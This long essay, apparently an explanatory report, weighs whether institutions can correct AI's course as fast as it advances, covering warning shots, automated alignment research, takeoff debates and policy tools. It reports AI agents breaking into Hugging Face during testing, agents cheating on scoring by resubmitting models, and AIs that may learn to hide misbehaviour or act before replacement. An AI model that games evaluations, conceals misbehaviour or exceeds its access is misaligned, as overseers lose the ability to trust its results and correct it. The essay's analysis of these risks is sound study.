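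The refinery deaths of 1924 were a warning about leaded petrol, but investigators could attribute them to careless handling of the concentrated additive, which left open whether exhaust fumes were dangerous. People can explain away an accident more easily if it differs from the larger harm it points to. This will probably be true of AI accidents too. If an agent breaks into one company's computers, its developer can truthfully say that this was not an attempt to take over the world, and that a particular safeguard was switched off.

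Companies can also quickly make an AI's warning signs disappear. Commenters on Barak's essay worry that developers will train a model against the misbehaviour they observe without removing its cause. The measured rate of misbehaviour would fall towards zero and look like progress, although the model might only have learned when not to misbehave. Developers may also tolerate some misbehaviour if a model is useful enough.

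A sufficiently capable AI might avoid causing moderate harm because it would expect people to shut it down. But an AI with only a small chance of success might act early if it expected a more powerful successor to replace it. Warning shots are therefore most likely to come from AIs that are less capable or that expect to be replaced soon.

So far, companies have responded to some warnings. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 fit Barak's prediction that failures will be visible before they are catastrophic. It is less clear whether the companies would keep responding if such incidents became routine, as damaged seals did at NASA.

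### Using AI to learn faster

If AI shortens the time between releases, it might also shorten the time needed to learn from each one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct misbehaviour in other models. Two of its three authors worked with Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

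The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they could not see the test questions. They were also not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the small model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

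To discourage narrow fixes, Chen and colleagues combined the test scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that brought no improvement on one test therefore scored zero overall. They also withheld another test from the agents. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on this test, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

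For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored, so its result partly reflects luck. The difference in cost is more convincing. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher, so a laboratory could afford to try many more ideas.

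In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This experiment is closer to the problem of using one generation of AI to correct the next, but Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8 had similar capabilities, and the test covered only the ten known failures.

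A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods that the paper reports as successes came from these attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might tamper with the scoring.

Faster fixes shorten only part of the learning time, because a company still has to find a failure before agents can work on it. Suppose a company that releases every three months spends five of the eight months in the earlier example noticing a failure and building a test for it, and the other three finding a remedy. If agents reduce those three months to a few days, the company can use the lesson in the second release after the original instead of the third. With 50% growth per release, the gap falls from 3.4 times to 2.3 times.

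Chen and colleagues also point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The same agents could widen the gap if companies also used them to build more capable models.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute are more doubtful about handing the harder parts of the research to AI agents. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Later experiments expose earlier mistakes in most sciences, but a mistaken safety assessment in alignment could lead a company to release the dangerous model before anyone found the error.

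They expect such errors to be hard to spot. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. If they all depend on the same false assumption, it could be as high as 30%, and running more tests of the same kind would not reduce it.

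Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the agents on research problems that people have already solved but the agents have not seen. Knowing the right answers, researchers could measure how often the agents reach a convincing but wrong conclusion and how often human reviewers fail to notice.

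## Whether AI is a faster point on a continuum or a break

If AI agents do most of the research on the next generation of AI, a century of experience with cars, pesticides and nuclear reactors may be a poor guide to correcting AI's course. Some writers expect AI to break with that history, while others think it will change the world about as gradually as electricity did. They often argue about several claims at once: that AI differs in kind from earlier technology, that it advances in jumps, and that it advances too fast for people to correct.

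Any of these can be true without the others. The atomic bomb was a sudden jump in explosive power, since the one that destroyed Nagasaki weighed less than five tonnes and released as much energy as about 20,000 tonnes of TNT. But a second country didn't test one until four years later. Leaded petrol was an ordinary industrial product that spread gradually, yet people took half a century to get rid of it. AI could likewise be unlike anything before it and develop slowly, or be an ordinary technology that develops too fast for legislatures.

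### Whether AI differs in kind

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that people who fear AI mostly fear the future in general. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he attributes this more to competition, chance and economic change than to careful reflection. Our distant descendants would therefore probably seem alien to us even without advanced AI. The forum post *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes him comparing worries about AI with worries about letting in too many immigrants or giving the young too much freedom to question tradition.

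In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), Hanson challenges people who think AIs are much more dangerous than human descendants. He argues that they must believe future humans would be far less likely than AIs to kill the generations before them, even if culture starts to change much faster, and he asks how sure they are of that. One reader answered that he and his friends welcome new technology in general but fear superhuman AI because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.

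Hanson would also rather wait. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that people know hardly anything about how future AIs will work or what they will do, and should tackle the problems once they can picture them concretely. This is good advice if the problems stay small while people learn about them, which his opponents doubt.

Even if Hanson is right that AI only brings forward changes that would have come anyway, the timing still affects people's ability to correct them. When values drift over 300 years, about ten generations each have a chance to object to something and change it. If the same drift takes 30 years, one generation has to make all the corrections.

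Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a difference in kind for another reason. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as a separate species. They focus on power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as one more tool, so they think the relevant contest is between people who use AI and AI acting alone.

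Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known opponents are the AI Futures Project, who wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon far exceeds human abilities. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group predicts that AI will start to improve itself repeatedly within two to ten years. It expects the resulting systems to make their estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

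In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agreed on when AI would stop being normal. They use "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both camps expect AI to be a normal technology. When it takes over one task, people will move to another, and some part of the work that it can't do will limit how fast the rest gets done. Strong AGI would remove this limit, because it could learn the new tasks as well as any person. Both camps accept that the result would not be normal if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

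Their disagreement about whether AI is a break is therefore largely a disagreement about when strong AGI will arrive. At the time of the joint essay, three of the *AI 2027* authors gave median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They also doubt that anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it could learn.

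### Whether AI advances in jumps

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the usual vocabulary for this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He calls the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff" and sorts takeoffs by how long they last, because that determines what people can do in the meantime.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, try one policy after another, build new institutions |
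| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions and plans, with little time to create new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they prepared beforehand |

In Bostrom's account, the speed of a takeoff equals the effort put into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. People supply nearly all the effort at first. Once the system supplies most of it, each improvement increases the effort available for the next, and progress can accelerate sharply unless further improvements become harder just as quickly. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

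Rapid change doesn't require a jump. A takeoff that lasts a few days could be smooth if plotted hour by hour. *AI 2027* predicts change that is very rapid but continuous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI research to become gradually more automated, and they doubt there will be a single moment when self-improvement begins. So the two camps don't disagree much about jumps.

Hanson has argued most directly against them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one, and that citations show no academic field progressing in large lumps. He concludes that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, which few researchers would say now.

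But Hanson's own work on economic history shows that a break in the trend doesn't need any single large invention. *Economics of the Singularity* (2008) estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years since industry took over. Farming and industry both grew out of countless small inventions, yet each multiplied the rate of growth many times over. If another change of this size came, the economy would double every month or faster.

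### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about speed alone. They imagine that everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 had come in the first ten years. The Moon landing would have happened in 1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The first atomic test would have followed the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

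If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up more than people's thinking does. MacAskill and Moorhouse also illustrate this by imagining a century in which technology changes at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day, about a tenth of the normal time. People would face the same number of decisions with a tenth of the time to read, argue, negotiate and reflect.

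MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can do most research, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They measure AI's research effort by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. In March 2025, they estimated that developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and that better algorithms were making that computing power three times as effective, for a combined gain of more than tenfold a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about as fast, and the computing power available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Each year, developers could therefore run about 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability as the year before.

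Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing more than 500 times faster, based on comparing annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. The gap is smaller when measured in doublings, at roughly 80 times, because the number of AI workers would double 4.6 times a year and human effort doubles about once every 18 years. That is still more than enough for their argument.

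Growth in AI research effort hardly matters until the total rivals that of human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think will probably happen within two decades. They calculate that research effort would then have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress, because the easier discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Their cautious scenario assumes that a lack of electric power has already stopped training runs from getting bigger and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year in that scenario, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

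The obvious objection is that research also needs experiments. If AI does a share s of a project instantly, and the remaining steps take as long as before and have to happen in order, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

Suppose thinking and writing take up 80% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes up the other 20%. Even if the thinking and writing took no time at all, the project would be only five times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require cutting the waiting to at most a tenth of the project's original time.

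MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow progress, and they raise the growth they require from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for it. They also expect AI to reduce these delays. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. The slowest field does not set the average pace of technology, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics did not advance at all.

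This argument works for the average, but correction also depends on which fields speed up. Software can improve without a physical test, but a vaccine has to go through trials in people, a new power line has to cross someone's land, and a regulator has to hold a hearing. If the fields that create a problem speed up more than the fields that remedy it, correction would get harder even if the average speedup were well below tenfold.

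Computing power is another constraint, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. If computing power for experiments grew 4.5 times a year while the number of AI researchers grew 25 times, each researcher's share would fall every year to less than a fifth of what it was the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow to about 10,000 times their 2025 size before electricity supply and other limits stop the growth.

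AI might get round this by finding better algorithms, which improve the next AI without extra chips. For this loop to speed up by itself, doubling the research effort has to more than double the software's performance. If it exactly doubles it, progress continues at a constant exponential pace. If it does less, each round of improvement takes longer than the last and the loop peters out. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from past efficiency gains that the chance of the loop accelerating is roughly even. Their main argument doesn't depend on the loop, although the most extreme forecasts do.

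### Why impact might stay slow

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect society to change at a pace set mostly by people and organisations, however fast AI itself improves. They start from almost the same premise as MacAskill and Moorhouse, that institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people will handle rapid change badly, whereas Kapoor and colleagues conclude that much of the change will not be rapid, because it has to wait for the institutions.

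Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay divides the path from an AI method to its effects into stages and identifies a speed limit at each. Inventing new methods may be slower than the number of research papers suggests, because AI researchers tend to concentrate on popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, and most now work on a single design, the transformer.

Turning a method into a useful product is slow wherever mistakes do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because a car can't crash a million times to learn. Developers may also have to repeat the learning in each industry, because much of what an organisation knows is unwritten.

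Adoption is slower still. Factory owners first replaced the central steam engine with electric power and gained little. They gained more when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. This reorganization took around 40 years. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, calls this last stage adaptation. He thinks it will take decades for AI and has hardly begun, even among programmers.

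Many statistics on the spread of AI count people who have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that safety concerns already slow adoption where errors are most serious, and they cite Epic's sepsis program as one example. But the program is also evidence against that claim, since hundreds of hospitals were using it by the time outside researchers exposed its weakness. Hospitals may adopt a product more quickly when it comes with software they already have than when it disrupts their work.

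### How fast AI is changing so far

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. The highest score was about 126 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). According to Epoch, the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It has since risen about 14 to 16 points a year, with no clear sign of a second acceleration. METR's time horizons also suggest a faster pace since 2024.

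This looks like a continuum with a change in slope. But the index averages many tests, so a sudden gain in one dangerous skill might barely move it. Its scale is also arbitrary, so we can't infer from a steady gain of 15 points a year whether the consequences grow steadily.

Adoption is growing more slowly. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026). At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months, compared with about four months for METR's time horizon. But the survey counts a firm once whether one employee uses AI or all of them do, so it would miss the rise in developers' output that He and colleagues found within one software company.

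The use of AI in AI research matters most to this dispute because it could speed up AI development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Despite the increase, the company found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

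The formula for experiments helps interpret this. The table is based on the generous assumption that AI does its share of the work instantly and that everything else takes as long as before.

| AI's share of the work | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

Nobody should expect a doubling at 26%, so Anthropic's result is consistent with both views. *AI 2027* predicts that the share will approach 100%, in which case the last few percentage points would matter more than all the earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the work to remain hard to automate, which would keep the speed-up modest. Even if the share rose by the same amount every month, most of the speed-up would come at the end, so a company that tracked only its overall pace would get little warning.

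Narayanan and his colleagues are trying to find out which part of research is hard to automate. In one project, they give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research question that people have already worked on for months but not yet published. Those people then judge the agents' papers, and in the first results they clearly rejected them. By contrast, in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents beat human researchers at fixing known failures in small models. A program scored every attempt, so the agents could tell whether they were improving. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

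Narayanan has said that he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. His keynote suggests that he does not think this has happened. Over about two years, the accuracy of leading models on his team's tests rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

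Reliability here includes consistency. Most tests give the same score to an agent that succeeds every time on 70% of the tasks and one that fails at random on three attempts in ten at any task. A company can use the first agent for the tasks it always completes, but nobody can leave the second alone with anything important.

### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions in 2025. They expect AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits success at these tasks and that trained people are already close to the limit. In chess, by contrast, a computer gains a great deal from calculating faster.

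*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

This result undermines the reasoning behind the prediction. If professionals were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI should not have been able to raise donations nearly threefold. But it does not quite refute the prediction itself, because nobody in such a study hands over their savings or leaks an employer's secrets. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out about earlier experiments of this kind, people often give to charity voluntarily, so a donation hardly shows that someone has acted against their own interests.

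The evidence on forecasting is weaker. In the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, entrants estimate the probability of events over the coming months. A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, ahead of most human entrants. Even first place would not settle the question, because the prediction concerns trained forecasters, especially teams with simple software, while the Cup mostly ranks individuals who chose to enter. The Cup also covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and with only about 60 questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings.

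The prediction has also become harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their 2025 guide that the limit can move as better data and training become available, and that advances in AI may improve human forecasters too. If the human team can use AI, it might tie only because it copied the machine's answer. A clear test would have to specify in advance which tools each side may use.

### Smooth growth can still outrun the response

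Even if AI develops continuously, society won't necessarily have time to adjust. In the earlier example, a problem becomes irreversible after six doublings and a response takes 20 months. With a doubling time of seven months, people have 42 months to respond, which is more than enough. If the doubling time then shortens by a few days every month, the time available also shrinks gradually, and it drops below 20 months when the doubling time reaches about three months and ten days. From then on, the same response comes too late, although a chart of AI progress would show no break.

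A sudden change can still be corrected. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was sudden, and the company corrected it within days. Whether people can correct a change depends on how its pace compares with their response time. Yudkowsky and Soares's one-try argument does not depend on a sudden jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this example uses the wrong rate. They argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society needs to keep up with its diffusion much more than with the speed at which laboratories improve their models. At the pace in the Census survey, adoption would less than double during a 20-month response. Under their framework, people can also intervene at many points, since a hospital, an insurer or a court can each stop a product that a laboratory has released.

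This is a strong reply for harms that grow with ordinary use, such as job losses or bad medical advice. For those, people probably have more time than METR's doubling times suggest. But several other kinds of harm can occur before AI is widely adopted.

The Hugging Face intrusion happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, before any customer had adopted them for this kind of work. If giving an agent tools and a route to the internet counts as deployment, then deployment begins inside the laboratory and diffusion no longer provides a delay. Some misuse also needs very few users. A model could help someone break into a power company even if most workers had not yet changed their routines.

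Diffusion is also slowest the first time. A company may need years to rebuild its work around AI, but after that its supplier can replace the model overnight and the company's staff may not notice. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar point in their guide. With earlier technology, people had to wait for prices to fall and cables to arrive, which gave them time to learn. New AI capabilities reach existing users immediately, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this probably makes diffusion slightly faster. The effect could be larger in organisations that let agents act without asking, because an upgrade there changes what happens even if nobody changes how they work.

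Slow diffusion can also delay protection. The joint essay points out that defenders can use AI against cyberattacks and other threats. But a hospital that takes ten years to adopt new software will be as slow to adopt these defences, while attackers can use AI without waiting for a committee to approve it.

Kapoor and colleagues have now made measuring AI self-improvement one of their main projects. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in 2025 that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI comes to improve itself. Narayanan still thinks self-improvement would change less than people expect. He distinguishes between AI that builds its successor, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy and AI that exceeds people at nearly everything, and argues that none of these automatically brings about another. Even if an AI could redesign itself in a week, a new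 cancer drug would still need clinical trials, which often take ten to fifteen years.

He is persuasive about cancer drugs, but whether the same limits apply to harm depends on the kind of harm. A cyberattack, for example, requires no clinical trial. To respond, people would also need to know that AI had started to improve so quickly. Both camps agree in the joint essay that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and possibly catastrophic, and they want companies to publish capability trends, safety incidents and test results promptly.

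## Making the response faster

Publishing test results and incidents promptly speeds up detection, but speeding up one step helps only if the next one doesn't delay the response. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the on-call staff let the test continue. An alert a week earlier would have achieved nothing if they had still done so. Making the response faster therefore requires finding out which step is slowest and what goes wrong when people hurry it.

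### Hearing about problems sooner

Aviation has one of the best systems for finding problems early. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to a NASA programme. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally does not penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. Investigators therefore learn about near misses that would otherwise go unreported.

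Incident reporting for AI is far less developed. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same. The public AI Incident Database takes its cases from the news, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They add that researchers know very little about how attackers use AI.

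*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that harm from AI is also harder to trace than harm from smoking, because AI's part in it is often indirect. Someone refused a bank loan may never learn that a model was involved. The paper therefore proposes collecting information at earlier stages too. Governments could track developers' use of computing power before a model exists, see test results before its release, and find out afterwards who uses it and for what.

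A faster response takes staff who understand the technology and have access to it. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, was still struggling to get frontier models before release. It has since made progress. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes the institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's flagship model.

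Collecting more reports can also leave more of them unread. If an agency received 10,000 a year and each took an hour to read, five people would have to read full-time, with no time left to investigate. Knight Capital's 97 warning emails failed because nobody read them.

### Commitments and powers set up beforehand

Companies and governments can shorten the decision step by choosing a response before they know whether they will need it. In a trigger commitment, a developer promises to take a specific action, such as delaying a release, if a test gives a certain result. This lets people debate the threshold before anyone is losing money because of it.

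In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger for society as a whole, such as the point at which AI has automated 50% of the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that if every advance in AI is modest, there will never be a day when everyone agrees that something serious is happening.

Agreeing on that number is easier than measuring it. Anthropic's figure of 26%, for instance, counts work that Claude "leads", which may not be the same as automated work. Two honest observers could disagree by months about when the share reached 50%. Anthropic had similar trouble with the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but could rewrite the policy because it was the only party to it.

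A government can respond faster if the law already gives someone the power to act. A regulator who can already order a company to withdraw an AI model might do so within days, whereas the EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act. American regulators could authorise a COVID-19 vaccine quickly in part because Congress had given them emergency powers sixteen years earlier.

Officials may also abuse such powers against companies they dislike, or hesitate to use them against popular products. The usual protections are a narrow scope, an expiry date and the right to appeal. Appeals cause less delay if the order stays in force while judges consider it, but OSHA's emergency standards often did not stay in force during appeals.

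### Rules that come up for review

Governments that decide quickly will make more mistakes, so they need a routine way to correct their rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for American programmes that had one. In planned adaptation, an agency commits in advance to re-evaluating a rule from scratch and organises research to inform that work. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), a conference report, presents this as an answer to the pacing problem.

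McCray and his colleagues examined 32 federal initiatives and found that only five qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without studying the effects, while the highway safety agency published a series of studies on how well its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

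The best example is air pollution regulation. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for the main pollutants every five years, a requirement that legislators added at the last minute. In each review, EPA scientists summarise the research on a pollutant and outside scientists check the summary before officials consider whether to change the standard.

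Early rules on soot and dust limited the total amount of particles in the air. Studies then showed that smaller particles were most strongly associated with illness. The EPA switched to limiting particles under 10 micrometres across in 1987, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress also gave the EPA more money for particle research than it had requested, and the agency planned the research around the coming reviews.

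The EPA had been measuring the wrong thing, so tightening the old limit would not have fixed the problem. The effect was probably large. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that clean-air rules provide about three quarters of the benefits of all US regulation and that controlling particles accounts for 90% of those benefits. They cannot show that the EPA would have been slower without mandatory reviews, but even with them it often missed the deadline, and it started several reviews only after someone sued.

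A five-year review cycle would be far too slow for frontier AI. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles fifteen times between reviews. A law could instead require a review whenever capability has risen by a set amount, although this again depends on a measurement that people trust.

Legislators can also force a review with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. Without one, a bad rule normally survives until enough legislators agree to repeal it. Sunset clauses are useful for restrictions that rest on thin evidence, because the restriction's supporters have to produce better evidence before the deadline.

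In practice, legislators may renew laws out of habit or let good ones lapse. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but then made fourteen of them permanent. A law protecting companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks had support in both parties but lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a federal budget dispute. A similar lapse in a law on AI incident reporting would slow detection.

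### Defences that limit harm

Some defences work before anyone knows what went wrong. A hospital with a backup generator can keep operating whether an AI system, a terrorist or a storm cut the power. Building such defences in advance mainly shortens the last step of the loop, because the remedy is already in place when the harm begins.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from a given AI capability once it has spread. The alternative is to change what AI can do or who can get it. They divide the path to harm into the use of an AI system, the initial harm and the wider impact, and people can intervene before each.

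| Intervention | Criminals use AI-written emails to steal weapon designs | Someone uses fake videos to manipulate an election |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make staff contact details hard to find | Criminalise interference; check that account holders are human |
| Defend against the initial harm | Train staff; require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Label AI-generated content; teach voters to spot it |
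| Remedy the impact | Plant false documents among the real ones | Investigate openly; in extreme cases, rerun the election |

To keep these defences up to date, society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor use the word in its more common sense, the ability to limit damage from a shock. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure resilience to advanced AI that starts from the particular outcome people want, such as withstanding a forecast shock.

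Resilience has the same weakness as tolerating more harm, since doubling what a country can withstand gains it only one doubling time. The country has to keep investing, even in years when nothing happens and the money looks wasted. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger. Resilience also helps little against a harm that nobody survives.

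### The adaptation buffer

Defenders often have some warning, because a new capability usually appears in a few companies' models before everyone can use it. Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare for what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

Toner thinks that trying to keep a dangerous capability from others forever would fail, because reaching a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company claimed to match the model for a tenth of that. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large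 plot of land.

She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a capability by months or years, and researchers can get better at forecasting capabilities so that preparation starts sooner. In the meantime, for example, power and water companies could improve their security, and health authorities could stockpile protective equipment and monitor for outbreaks.

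The lag between closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long the buffer lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

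The true buffer may be longer. *How far behind are open models* argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would make the buffer nearly eight months instead of four. Many people also lack the hardware to run the largest open models, though a well-funded criminal group could rent it. But the buffer would end immediately if someone stole a closed model's weights.

With a buffer of four months, only some kinds of response would finish in time:

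| Response | Time taken | Number of four-month buffers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws a faulty GPT-4o update | 4 days | 0.03 |
| COVID-19 vaccine, from the virus's genome to authorisation | 11 months | 2.8 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from signature to first duties | 12 months | 3 |
| Average OSHA safety standard | 93 months | 23 |

Software companies can fix many security flaws within four months, but a hospital may take years to replace a scanner that no longer gets updates. Most preparation therefore has to start before a capability appears, which makes forecasting more valuable than you would expect from the average lag.

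Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if several threats arrive together. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She does not expect the strategy to work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before OpenAI had released anything.

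### Testing before release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that governments be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. He explains that Anthropic had previously backed laws requiring mainly disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. In Anthropic's own voluntary policies, he writes, a fixed list of requirements can lead to 95% of the effort going to things that hardly matter.

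He thinks that Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed security experts, shows that the risks are now concrete enough for binding rules. He takes the FAA as his example, since an aircraft has to pass technical tests before it can carry passengers. For models above a certain amount of training computation, he proposes that:

- independent testers assess the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three
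- the government can block a release or reverse it if the tests show an unacceptable risk in one of those areas
- developers protect their models' weights against theft
- developers promptly report safety incidents in the same four areas

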